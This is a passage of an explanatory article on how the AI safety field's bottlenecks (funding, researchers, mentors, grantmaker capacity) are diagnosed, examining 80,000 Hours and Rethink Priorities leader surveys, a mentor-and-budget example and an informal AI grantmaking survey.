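# Evidence used to diagnose bottlenecks in the AI safety field

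## What a bottleneck claim says and what would count as evidence

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its people work in nonprofits, universities, government institutes and AI companies, and a handful of philanthropic funders pay for much of the nonprofit work. For more than a decade, those who fund, staff or advise the field have argued about what holds it back, which they tend to call the bottleneck. Some say the field lacks money. Others say it lacks researchers, experienced people to supervise them, managers, or staff who can judge grant applications. Much of the argument, and much of the early evidence, comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Only some of the movement's organisations work on AI safety.

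The claim that the field lacks people seems to conflict with what job-seekers see. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and concluded that the field is short of several kinds of people, especially senior ones. Yet anecdotal reports in the same review suggest that openings for generalists often draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom satisfy the employer. Many fellowships (fixed-term training or research programmes, usually with a mentor) admit fewer than 3% of applicants. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* is a first-person account of applying for about 25 roles in the wider effective altruist job market. Each role reportedly drew hundreds of candidates, and one drew more than 1,200.

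This confusion has harmed people. Organisations described themselves as "talent-constrained", meaning that a lack of suitable people held them back more than a lack of money, and capable graduates took that as encouragement to apply. *The career and the community* (2019) calls the term "a very misleading phrase" and describes recent graduates who could not find jobs in effective altruism and lost faith in the movement.

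Development economists face a similar puzzle. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, observe that aid agencies stress the importance of skills while governments in poor countries worry about unemployed graduates. They distinguish several ways in which both concerns can be justified. A country may have too few skilled people. It may have enough, but some may be queueing for government jobs or shut out by licensing rules. Or firms may find hiring too costly or too risky. Each explanation has a counterpart in AI safety. There may be too few people who can lead a research team. Such people may exist in industry but never hear of the job. Or a six-person organisation may be unable to spare the senior staff time that a newcomer needs. A funder would spend money differently in each case.

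### Marginal value, and what people mistake for it

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input that would raise the field's useful output most if the field had a little more of it and everything else stayed the same. What matters is the input's marginal value, meaning what one more unit would add, rather than what the average unit contributes. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) used this idea to build a method for advising governments, and they warn against simply attacking whatever looks worst. For example, removing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for a country's growth if firms have no projects they want to borrow for.

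A large total need is poor evidence of a bottleneck. A field might require five hundred more researchers to finish its agenda and still gain nothing from adding one, if nobody can supervise or pay that person. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, and few would deny that the need was real. But Santos and Hani found that although Ghana expanded its schooling faster than Thailand, Thailand's income boomed and Ghana's did not. They attribute part of this disappointing result to schools where children learned little, so it may be a similar mistake to count graduates of training programmes as finished researchers.

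High average value can also mislead because it doesn't show how much one more person would add. Suppose ten researchers have produced most of a field's good results. Their average output is impressive, but it is very little guide to what an eleventh would produce, since the best problems or the only good supervisors may already be taken. Some readers made a similar mistake with surveys by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Leaders of effective altruist organisations valued their recent hires very highly, and these readers inferred that hiring more people must be the top priority. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* rejects this inference because recent hires have already been through a search, training and a period of earning trust, all of which the next hire would still need.

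An organisation may struggle for months to fill a post because the right people are rare, or because it can take in only so many newcomers at once. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) describes organisations of under thirty people that have, in effect, a fixed number of hiring slots a year. Managers have to train each new person, a bad hire can undo the work of several good ones, and running the search takes senior staff away from other work for weeks. Economists would call this a limit on absorptive capacity, the number of people or the amount of money an organisation can put to good use in a given time. A commenter under the same post suggested replacing "talent bottleneck" with "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck". Employers can also make their own jobs hard to fill. *Senior EA ops roles* argues that organisations advertise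 senior operations jobs full of mundane tasks, signal that they will discount the newcomer's judgement, and distrust outsiders to the movement. If that is right, finding more candidates would not fill those jobs, though improving the jobs might.

### Ten mentors and sixty juniors

A small invented case makes the definition easier to use. A field has ten mentors, each of whom can supervise four junior researchers, and sixty juniors who could do the work. A junior post costs $150,000 a year. The budget for junior posts is $6 million, and the mentors' pay comes from somewhere else. The number of filled posts is the smallest of three limits:

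posts = min(juniors, 4 × mentors, budget ÷ $150,000) = min(60, 40, 40) = 40

Twenty juniors are idle. Adding an eleventh mentor doesn't put any of them to work, because there are then places for forty-four juniors but money for only forty. Adding $600,000 instead doesn't help either, because there is still supervision for only forty. With both the mentor and the $600,000, four more juniors start work. The field can keep adding mentors and money together until it has fifteen mentors and $9 million, which is enough to employ all sixty juniors.

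Juniors are not the bottleneck here, since a sixty-first would only lengthen the queue. Mentors and money also fail the marginal test when either is added alone. The field needs more of both at once, so an analyst who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that nothing was holding it back.

Losing a resource has a different effect from gaining more of it. If a mentor leaves, four juniors lose their supervision, while a $150,000 budget cut loses one junior a post. A leader could correctly say both that losing a mentor would be a disaster and that adding another would make no difference. An estimate of what it would take to make up for losing somebody therefore measures only the effect of the loss.

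The model in *Growth Diagnostics* allows for such interactions. It divides the gain from slightly easing one distortion in an economy into a direct effect and the sum of indirect effects through every other distorted activity. Hausmann and colleagues think the indirect effects are nearly impossible to work out in advance, so they advise reformers to start where the direct effect is largest. This is sensible for a finance ministry with forty possible reforms, but it fails in the mentor example because the whole gain comes from the interaction.

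An outsider can see many applicants, leaders who call themselves talent-constrained, and a fully spent budget, but not the three limits themselves. In the table, only the budget changes, while the mentors and juniors stay the same.

| Budget for junior posts | Posts filled | Idle juniors | Money left over | Posts gained from one more mentor | Posts gained from $600,000 more | Posts gained from both |
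|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5 million | 30 | 30 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $6 million | 40 | 20 | none | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $7.5 million | 40 | 20 | $1.5 million | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Surplus applicants appear in every row, so they cannot show which input is short. Leaders might also call themselves talent-constrained in every row. With the two larger budgets they would mean that they lack mentors, and with the smallest a leader might still say it after an exhausting hiring round. A fully spent budget rules out the bottom row, but even all three signs together cannot distinguish the top row, where more money alone would help, from the middle row, where it would go unspent. To separate those two, somebody would have to find out whether the mentors have room for more juniors, or observe what happens when the budget changes.

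The arithmetic simplifies real cases. A real mentor can take on a fifth junior and supervise all five a little worse, and some juniors hardly need supervising, so extra input usually adds at least a little. 80,000 Hours similarly says that bottlenecks are a matter of degree, and that donations usually remain useful even when a field's worst shortage is of a particular skill.

A common definition of a talent constraint works for one of the example's budgets but not the other. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), a kind of talent constrains a cause if adding a paid worker who has it would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that person's salary. With the $7.5 million budget, this is true of mentors but not juniors, which largely explains the opening puzzle of how an organisation can turn away hundreds of people and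 honestly complain that it cannot find the ones it needs. With $6 million, the definition does not help, because neither a mentor nor the mentor's salary would add anything.

80,000 Hours later regretted the general term and asked people to name the particular skill instead. It also records a second usage, in which an organisation is talent-constrained when people who could take a job there would typically do more for it by taking the job than by earning to give, which means working for a high salary and donating much of it. 80,000 Hours points out that the answer then depends on what the candidate could earn elsewhere. An organisation looking for a chief operating officer counts as less constrained than one looking for a community organiser, even if the two hires would add the same value, because operating officers could make bigger donations. An organisation may also be funding-constrained,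 meaning that it could do substantially more good work with more money, and be short of a rare skill at the same time. Or it may have enough money and talent but be limited by management time or ideas.

### If funders do their job, is there a bottleneck at all?

One can accept all of this and still doubt that there is a bottleneck. If the last dollar spent on training mentors does more good than the last dollar spent on junior posts, a funder who can move money freely will shift it from junior posts to mentor training until the two do equal good. If V is the value of the field's work, xᵢ the amount of input i and pᵢ its price, a funder who has allocated well ends with (∂V/∂xᵢ) ÷ pᵢ equal for every input that receives money. No input is then the bottleneck, because an extra dollar does as much good on any funded input as on any other.

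Funders reason this way. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) names equalising marginal returns as one of two main frameworks for its global health and wellbeing grants, a portfolio separate from its AI safety work. Large donors in general spread their money because returns diminish as they put more into any one thing, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024). The same logic applies to the mentor example if money can buy mentors. Say $300,000 a year brings an experienced engineer into a mentoring role. One mentor and four junior posts then cost $900,000, or $225,000 per junior post, and the shortage is of money rather than mentors.

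More funding does not necessarily buy more talent. In 2015, 80,000 Hours argued that higher salaries would not help much in AI safety because the relevant skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the research. It expected returns to stay more uneven for talent than for funding, because funders can move money to a known gap quickly, while a trusted team takes years to build. Its later account fits that expectation. Large new funders entered its priority fields from about 2014, demand for certain posts jumped, and the supply of people had still not caught up about four years later.

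Much of the money also comes with limits on its use. Zurek estimates that well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and reports that constraints on its positioning keep it from funding whole groups of projects. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that its donors care about different causes and that their dollars "are not fungible". A funder that advises such donors cannot freely move money between causes until returns are equal.

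Someone also has to know what the returns are. Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. One of them, Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving, says his team leaves many things undone because it lacks the capacity to think about them. Funders with different beliefs may also fail to coordinate, a possibility that the Global Priorities Institute lists among its open research questions.

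These replies are enough to reject the claim that returns must be equal, but they do not show which input has the highest return or that the differences are large. The objection still has some force as a presumption. When someone reports a large gap that everyone has known about for years and that money could close cheaply, it is fair to ask why no funder has closed it. Even a sound diagnosis goes out of date. 80,000 Hours noticed that some jobs that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart.

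### Where the evidence comes from

A few organisations produce most of the evidence, and several of them hire, train or fund the people it concerns. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers and surveyed effective altruist leaders in the late 2010s. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) drew on 37 respondents, including people from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but also from animal and global health charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism organises the movement's conferences and runs its main online forum. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveys people in effective altruism and has written about its own recruitment. MATS runs one of the best-known AI safety fellowships, which pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors.

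Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants to individuals and young projects, many of them in AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

The published evidence falls into several kinds, each suited to a different question. *What do people make of growth diagnostics* quotes Hausmann, who compares identifying constraints to a doctor's differential diagnosis: different sets of constraints should produce different symptoms, so one looks for the symptoms that distinguish them.

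Surveys that ask leaders to value a hire in donations can show how much a leader thinks the organisation would lose if a particular person left. In the mentor example, that loss is the four posts that would go, which is different from the value of adding another mentor. Ratings and lists of missing skills show what people close to the work notice they lack. Interviews can help explain why, such as whether a manager who asks for "researchers" wants more applicants or people who need no supervision. Counts of vacancies and applicants measure how many people want to enter and how selective employers are, but not how many rejected applicants could have done the job. Salaries show what employers will pay to attract somebody, and sometimes whether paying more brings in the people they lack.

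Unspent money is evidence about whether funding is the limit only if one also knows why it is unspent. A sudden change in funding is more useful because it resembles the experiment in the table, where $600,000 is added or removed and one counts the posts. Studies that look back at trainees, hires and grants estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the programme or the money. They can show whether a fellowship changed its fellows' careers, or whether another candidate would have done a job nearly as well (known in the field as replaceability). To provide evidence about a bottleneck, they must also estimate what the last few places or dollars achieved, since a programme with an excellent average record may still gain little from growing.

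## Asking leaders what a hire is worth in donations

One way to investigate whether a field is short of money or staff is to ask its leaders how much of one they would trade for the other. 80,000 Hours tried this in 2017 and again in 2018, when it asked leaders in effective altruism how much money would make up for losing a recent hire for three years. Many of the answers were in the millions of dollars, far above the salaries involved.

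### Who answered, and what they said

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports survey answers from 38 people, most of whom filled in the form at the EA Leaders Forum, a meeting in Oakland, California. Six others declined to take part. 80,000 Hours repeated the survey at the same event in June 2018, when 37 people answered and 18 did not.

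AI safety made up a small part of both surveys. The 37 respondents in 2018 included one each from AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI. Others worked on AI some of the time, for instance at Open Philanthropy, which had four respondents. 80,000 Hours classed ten people as working on the long-term future, the category that would include AI. Only 27 people answered the question about senior hires, and because 80,000 Hours kept individual answers private, outsiders can't tell whether the five were among them. The question barely makes sense for DeepMind, which belongs to Google and isn't funded by donations.

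The question's wording changed between the two years. In 2017, leaders were asked what compensation they would have needed for a typical recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years. In 2018, they were asked what sum would make them "indifferent about that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three. Leaders in 2017 therefore had to imagine a hire arriving three years late, by which time someone else might have taken the job, while those in 2018 had to imagine losing a colleague their team had come to rely on. Only the 2018 wording clearly measures retention value, the sum a leader says would compensate for losing someone already hired, trained and trusted, and one would expect it to produce higher figures.

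| | Senior hire, 2017 | Senior hire, 2018 | Junior hire, 2017 | Junior hire, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1 million | $3 million | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million | $1 million | $3.21 million |

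In 2018 the 90th-percentile answer for a senior hire was more than fifty times the 10th-percentile answer, and nine of the 27 respondents named $10 million or more. The means depend heavily on a few very high answers. In 2017 the mean for a junior hire was above the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten leaders gave a figure below the mean. 80,000 Hours found that a single respondent had raised that year's mean for senior hires from $3.6 million to $7.6 million (its original report gives slightly lower means than the later one). With about two dozen answers, that respondent's figure must have been near $100 million, and it was intentional.

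80,000 Hours called the 2018 answers "very similar" to those of 2017. That is fair for the means and the top of the senior range, but the senior median tripled and the junior median nearly doubled. The tripling does not show that senior people had become three times scarcer in ten months, because the question and some of the respondents had changed. If people answer in round numbers, the median of 27 answers can also shift a long way when a handful of them move from one round number to the next.

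The surveys also covered how much the timing of donations and hires matters. Leaders said what donation in three years' time would be as good as $100,000 today. The median answer in 2018 implied a discount rate of 16% a year, close to the 14% of 2017, so $100,000 now was worth about $156,000 three years later. In 2018, leaders were also asked for the first time to make this judgement about people. They thought of their last good hire and said how long a delay would make two such people only as good as the one they got. The median answer was two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. Three respondents said six months, which implies 300% a year.

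Leaders' answers implied that they were in much more of a hurry for people than for money. But a few of them told 80,000 Hours that they placed little value on the second person because their organisation did not need two people with the same skills. For these leaders, two later hires are worth barely more than one, so almost any delay makes one hire now the better choice, and the implied rate is very high even without any real urgency. 80,000 Hours found the rates for hires "astonishingly high" and advised against changing career plans because of them.

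### What the question left out

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, a 2019 reappraisal, uses a hypothetical figure to illustrate the advantage a recent hire has over the next one. If a hiring round takes a month of senior staff time, and the organisation values that month at $100,000, someone already on staff is worth $100,000 more than an equally good outside candidate.

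A hiring round may also fail. In its 2018 recruitment of research analysts, Open Philanthropy usually could not tell which candidates would fit until about two months into an in-person trial. An organisation can spend over a year searching, selecting and training, then find that it chose wrongly and have to start again. 80,000 Hours notes that if this time and effort explains much of the high dollar values leaders place on hires, one could say the movement's bottleneck is vetting candidates. A lack of able people is a very different diagnosis, but it would be consistent with the same dollar values.

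Staff also take up their managers' time, and the question included no reminder to subtract the cost of it. 80,000 Hours gives an example with three candidates. Each would take a tenth of a manager's time, at a cost of $100,000 a year per candidate. Candidate A would produce work worth $150,000 a year, B $110,000 and C $100,000. Once the cost of the manager's time is subtracted, A adds $50,000 a year, B adds $10,000 and C adds nothing. A is therefore worth five times as much to the employer as B, although A's output is worth only 36% more.

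Suppose A gets the job and A's manager fills in the survey, leaving salaries aside. A manager who counts only the lost work will write $450,000, or three years at $150,000 a year. One who also counts the time they would get back will write $150,000. One who also considers that B could take over will write $120,000, perhaps plus something for the trouble of hiring B. The question did not say whether the organisation could refill the post, so all three answers are honest, even though they differ almost fourfold for the same employee.

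80,000 Hours had the impression that most respondents thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes. In 2017, many people answered one of the trickier questions with 1/x when they meant x. In 2018, respondents may also have remembered the previous year's figures. 80,000 Hours admits this, but partly defends the results by saying that respondents consistently gave high answers and that people had largely accepted such figures since it published the first set. If leaders already knew what their peers said in 2017, their 2018 answers don't independently confirm those figures.

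80,000 Hours also suspects that leaders may overestimate what a hire is worth, because losing someone is easier to picture than how the team would adjust or what it could do with a few million dollars. People tend to overestimate how unhappy a misfortune will make them in a similar way. Leaders could instead understate a hire's value if they answer in a hurry and forget that a junior employee can become a manager and make further hiring possible, or if they feel awkward about naming a sum that could put donors off.

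### What a donation is worth to the organisation

Even a leader who values a colleague perfectly can give a misleading price, because the price also depends on what an extra donation would achieve:

stated price = value of the hire ÷ value of a marginal dollar to that organisation

The values of a hire and a donation have to be measured in the same unit, such as the good a dollar does at another worthwhile charity. Suppose losing a senior colleague for three years would do as much harm as taking $300,000 from that charity. A leader whose organisation would use an extra dollar equally well should ask for $300,000. If the organisation already has nearly all the money it can use, so that an extra dollar there does only a tenth as much good, its leader should ask for $3 million. The 2018 senior median may therefore be worth $3 million or $300,000 in money that others could use, and the survey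 data can't distinguish the two.

The division fails in the extreme case where extra money is worth nothing to the organisation. In the earlier example of mentors and juniors, no donation on top of the $7.5 million budget could make up for a lost mentor, although only four junior posts were at stake. A leader can avoid the problem by imagining that the organisation passes the money on to someone who needs it. But the question was about compensation to the leader's own organisation, and 80,000 Hours doubts that respondents thought of giving the money away.

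Answers to another 2017 question give some idea of whether a tenth is realistic. 80,000 Hours asked how much more good respondents would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. The median answers, from 18 people, were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. If doubling a budget adds 28% to the good done, the new dollars do on average 28% as much as the old ones. The 10th-percentile answer for funding was 4%, which makes a new dollar worth a twenty-fifth of an old one. These ratios compare an organisation's new money with its existing money rather than with money elsewhere, but some leaders evidently thought that extra funding would do very little for them. The median answers also make the gap between the value of more people and more money look much narrower than the million-dollar prices did.

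In 2018, 80,000 Hours also put the three-year question to staff at animal welfare and global poverty charities. The median answers from the six who responded were $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, about a tenth of the main sample's figures. Their colleagues may have been easier to replace, but the entire gap could also be due to tighter budgets, which make each dollar more valuable, or to chance, since only six people answered.

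The 2018 question closest to AI safety asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and for someone able to join an AI strategy team it was $1.43 million. This question is closer to what a funder needs to know because it concerns gaining a person rather than keeping one. 80,000 Hours expected a whole new career to be valued at more than three years of an existing one, but $2.5 million is less than the $3 million that leaders wanted for three years of a typical senior hire.

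One possible reason is that Open Philanthropy had better alternative uses for its money than a small, well-funded organisation did. Respondents could only guess what those uses were. Some may have assumed that the payment would displace that year's grants for similar work. Others may have thought of the last dollar the funder would ever spend, perhaps on global health thirty years later.

### How far to believe the figures

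80,000 Hours argued in 2019 that one employee could reasonably be valued at several million dollars. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, then had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year to its top choices. If, for example, a new employee made those recommendations 3% better, the improvement would be worth $9 million over three years. Subtracting $3 million for managers' time and $300,000 for salary leaves nearly $6 million.

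80,000 Hours stressed that these numbers were illustrative. The result depends on the size of the improvement, which is very hard to observe. If it were 1%, the same employee would cost slightly more than they added. Still, the example shows that a reasonable person could arrive at a price in the millions. It may not carry over well to AI safety. A grantmaker who directs large sums might do a similar calculation, but most researchers don't direct such sums.

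The reappraisal also argues that the person an organisation chose may have been far better than the runner-up. An employer that hires a couple of people a year picks from the top of its applicants, where the gaps are widest. Among a hundred people whose heights follow a normal distribution, the gap between the tallest and the second tallest is about as large as the gap between the 36th and the 50th, and output at work is probably more skewed than height. But the difference matters for hiring only as far as the employer can spot it beforehand, and nobody has measured how far that is for these jobs.

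80,000 Hours advised job-seekers, employers and funders not to rely on the precise numbers, because it thought mistakes had probably inflated them and it could not say how much each of its other explanations contributed. It still took the survey as evidence that leaders say they value their recent hires very highly, plausibly above a donation of $100,000 or more a year to the same organisation. This is useful to someone who works at one of these organisations and is considering leaving for a high-paying job in order to donate to it, but much less useful to someone who would donate to a poorer organisation instead.

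The reappraisal includes a rough draft of a better question, which 80,000 Hours had not yet tested. A leader imagines being about to make their next junior or senior hire when a genie makes two offers. The genie can create an extra applicant, who beats the next best applicant by the same percentage as the last hire seemed to when chosen. Or it can distribute $X among any people or organisations the leader names. The leader then gives the value of X that would make the offers equally good.

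The new question avoids several faults of the old one. The leader now judges a candidate who has not started work, and compares that candidate with a runner-up who would also need managing. Both options are gains, whereas the old question compared a loss with a gain, and people often feel losses more strongly. The money can go wherever it is most useful, so having ample funds no longer leads an organisation's leader to give a higher figure. But most people would need to read the new question several times. 80,000 Hours worried that respondents are better at judging real colleagues than hypothetical strangers, and that every added condition makes an intuitive answer less reliable.

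### Best candidate, second-best candidate or nobody

The most recent published survey of this kind appears to be one that Rethink Priorities ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum. The forum is a meeting for leaders of organisations that build and support the effective altruism movement. The 25 respondents were there mainly to discuss the movement's branding and funding, so their answers are weak evidence about AI safety research groups.

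The three questions separate values that the earlier surveys had conflated. The first is how much compensation the leader would want for hiring their second choice instead of their first. The second is how much they would want for leaving the role empty. The third is how much money effective altruism as a whole would need, held by a major funder for instance, to make up for missing out on someone with the lifetime impact of a typical hire.

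| What the compensation is for | Junior, mean | Senior, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the role empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The community missing out on such a person | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

These figures are means of answers that typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities prefers means because they reflect the total value of many hires, but it warns that they can greatly exceed the value of a typical hire.

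On these figures, hiring the second choice loses about a third as much value as hiring nobody. An organisation would therefore keep roughly two-thirds of the value of filling a post if its favourite turned the job down. A retention value that leaves out the second choice could be about three times too high.

The median respondent valued hiring their second-choice junior candidate, rather than nobody, at $95,000. Rethink Priorities notes that making a hire may cost an organisation about this much, in which case the runner-up is often not worth hiring. An employer in that position would turn away good applicants while offering a lot for a slightly better one, and more applicants like the runner-up would not help it.

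The figure of $1.45 million is far below the earlier means of over $7 million for a senior hire, but the drop is not evidence that the shortage had eased, because the questions differed. The earlier question was about an existing employee whom everyone would lose for three years, with no adjustment for a replacement, as Rethink Priorities points out. The 2024 wording sets no period, so one leader may have priced a few months of delay and another the hire's entire stay.

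The problem of whose dollars are being counted arises here too. The first two questions are about compensation to the organisation, while the third is about money that could go to a major funder. Rethink Priorities still subtracts the dollar value of an empty role from that of a person joining the community. It gets $1.8 million for a junior hire and $6 million for a senior one, and treats these differences as the value of what the person will do beyond the job at hand. The subtraction is valid only if a dollar does as much good at the organisation as it does with the funder. If the organisation's dollar is worth half as much as the funder's, the $272,222 for an empty role becomes $136,111 in the funder's money, and the later career looks even more valuable. For an organisation desperate for cash, the correction makes the later career look less valuable.

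Respondents had half an hour for the entire survey. One wrote afterwards that this felt rushed for such difficult questions, and another would have preferred working groups for the questions about money. When someone suggested asking each question in several ways to check for consistency, the objection was that people already found the survey too long. One author replied that different wordings over the years had kept producing very high valuations, and guessed that if these were misleading, the cause was more likely a wish to give socially desirable answers than confusion. A smaller survey of other organisations showed no sign of lower valuations, but only five people answered that part.

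### Would a 10% chance of a recruit justify $200,000?

Rethink Priorities tentatively concludes from the third question that a project that brings in at least one person a year of the calibre of a typical junior employee would seem to warrant a budget of $2 million. Even a 10% chance of one such recruit "might seem to justify" $200,000, which is roughly 10% of $2,037,500. But the same survey also supports much smaller sums, depending on what happens to the recruit.

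If the recruit takes a job that a good runner-up would otherwise have had, the employer gains $88,737 on the mean estimate, and a 10% chance of that is worth about $8,900. If the job would have stayed empty, the chance is worth about $27,200. It is worth $200,000 only if one counts decades of later work, which the respondents had to imagine. The smaller sums ignore those later years and whatever the displaced runner-up does instead. Still, one small group's answers can be used to defend budgets that differ more than twentyfold.

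The large figure also applies only to somebody as good as the people these organisations hire. Most people who attend a talk or join a student group will never get such a job. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2019 that any one application had less than a 10% chance of success, and sometimes much less. The project must also make a difference to whether or when such a person joins, which Rethink Priorities recognises by requiring the recruitment to be counterfactual. If a student would have joined two years later anyway, the gain is two years.

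Respondents estimated the value of one additional hire, which should fall as more people are hired. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 20 effective altruist organisations had between 20 and 40 openings a year. Funding 200 projects at $200,000 each, with a 10% chance of success, would cost $40 million and produce about 20 recruits. That is enough to fill at least half of those openings, so many of the recruits would compete with one another.

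Even if the $2 million figure is exactly right, a funder who pays that much gains nothing, because it is the amount at which the community would be indifferent. If another project offers the same 10% chance for $30,000, the funder should pay for that one first. The survey gives a reason to look for people who can recruit at low cost, and a loose ceiling on what to pay them.

### What people who know AI grantmaking would trade

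Another survey, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, dealt only with AI. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), and especially in alignment grantmaking, to compare the value of different things a grant might buy. The blogger received 61 replies and dropped 11, mostly because the respondent had failed a comprehension question at the start, leaving 50.

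The blogger used a researcher as the unit of value, because a dollar means different things to people who manage very different amounts of money. The unit was one extra technical alignment researcher, of typical rather than marginal quality, graduating from a programme like MATS. Respondents said how many of these researchers other things were worth, such as a new AI journalist or $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared their values. The median answer for the $1 million was eight researchers, or $125,000 each. Giving the money to a grantmaker avoids one fault of the earlier surveys, because a grantmaker's job is to find good uses for it.

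The $125,000 is a twentieth of what leaders in 2018 thought Open Philanthropy should pay for someone able to do technical safety research at a leading organisation, and about a sixteenth of the 2024 mean for a junior recruit. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. A new graduate of a training programme may never get a job in the field, while the leaders were valuing people assumed to have one. Commenters were also unsure whether "creating" a researcher meant only training someone who was already a good candidate or included everything that had made them one.

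Because every item was valued in researchers, readers could compare any two items, and several did. The medians implied that improving American AI policy by five percentage points was worth about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 13 technical AI academics, or 32.5 people who make good explanatory videos. One commenter thought this value was far too low, because the government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Others doubted that "five percentage points" meant anything definite. The respondents had compared each item only with a researcher, so it is possible that none of them would accept these trades.

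However, the answers showed a pattern. A commenter who looked at the raw data found that people who favoured one kind of policy work tended to favour other kinds, and the same was true of outreach and technical work. The results also changed little when the blogger separated policy people from technical people, or gave more weight to the respondents they trusted most. This suggests that people understood the task, though they could still have shared the same wrong answer. The blogger recommended using the results only as "a very rough starting point".

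In a comment, somebody who appears to have worked at MATS wrote that the blogger's rounded figure of $100,000 was four to five times what the programme spent to add one person to a cohort. That looks like a strong case for expansion. Another commenter objected that the last person admitted is worse than the typical graduate. Most participants have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours on preparation, or have had help from other institutions, which cost money too.

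The first commenter answered that MATS does not admit people from a single ranked list. Mentors choose by their own criteria and rarely compete for the same applicants, and one more place sometimes lets the programme support a mentor it would otherwise have left out. In that case the money pays for supervision as well as a junior researcher, and the extra place might be worth as much as any other. Settling the disagreement would require comparing what the last people admitted went on to do with what the rest did, and asking respondents to value a typical graduate cannot provide that comparison.

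## Ratings, skill lists and interviews about what organisations lack

In the same surveys, 80,000 Hours gave the leaders who struggled to price a hire an easier task. They rated how far talent and funding each constrained their organisation, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average ratings for 2017 were 2.6 for talent and 1.1 for funding, according to a table 80,000 Hours published a year later (its original report gave 2.5 and 1.2). In 2018 they were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding. In both years, leaders evidently saw talent as the greater constraint.

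### What a rating of 2.8 means

Ratings have no unit, so a leader's rating of 3 for talent and 1 for funding doesn't show that people are three times as scarce as money, or that one more hire would do more good than a donation equal to the hire's salary. A funder needs the second comparison, but the ratings don't provide it. In the earlier mentor example with the $6 million budget, one leader might rate both constraints at 4 because the field is stuck without more of each, while another might rate both at 0 because more of either alone would not help.

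The averages also don't show how much organisations differed. In both years the 10th-percentile rating for funding was 0 and the 90th-percentile rating was 3, so a few organisations probably needed money badly even though the group as a whole did not.

80,000 Hours noticed that many organisations rated neither constraint as heavy. It guessed that they had already reached their best size, or that they lacked something else, such as "insights" or "management capacity". Leaders could not record that on the two scales. A leader who was short of managers could rate the talent constraint high, because managers count as talent, or low, because plenty of good researchers were applying.

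Leaders can give the same talent rating for different reasons. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders what they might do if they tried to spend more money on attracting talent. One replied that qualified people "just don't really exist". Another thought the bottleneck was "coming to trust and train people", and that there was no shortage of people who could eventually do the work. Both could reasonably have rated talent at 4. A funder might help the first leader's organisation by training new people, but the second leader's organisation would need more of its managers' time.

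The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) compiled the next survey with 80,000 Hours in the summer of 2019, and 33 of the 56 people who received it replied. As before, few of them worked mainly on AI safety. The scale now ran from 1 to 5, with a description at each end. A 5 for funding meant "you are considering shrinking to avoid running out of money". A 1 for talent meant that the organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or capacity to absorb them. A leader with many excellent applicants but nobody to manage new hires should therefore rate talent at 1, so the rating measures the supply of people separately from the organisation's capacity to take them on.

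CEA also let leaders name other constraints. At least ten of the 17 comments it published concern management, supervision, mentoring or onboarding. One leader wrote that they could have hired more researchers if they had been able to offer better supervision. Another organisation had frozen hiring because it had no permanent chief executive.

To compare the two years, CEA added one point to every 2018 rating and concluded that views of both constraints had changed very little. The adjustment assumes that leaders would treat 0 on the old scale like 1 on the new one. But a leader with good applicants and no managers might have answered 3 in 2018 and 1 in 2019 even if nothing had changed at their organisation. The stable averages are therefore weaker evidence of a stable shortage than they appear. CEA suggested that established organisations had found money and people about as fast as they grew,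 and expected newer and smaller ones to be in a different position.

### From "talent gaps" to particular skills

When 80,000 Hours dropped the general term "talent gaps" in April 2019, a few months before that survey, it listed four kinds of people that work on AI especially needed:

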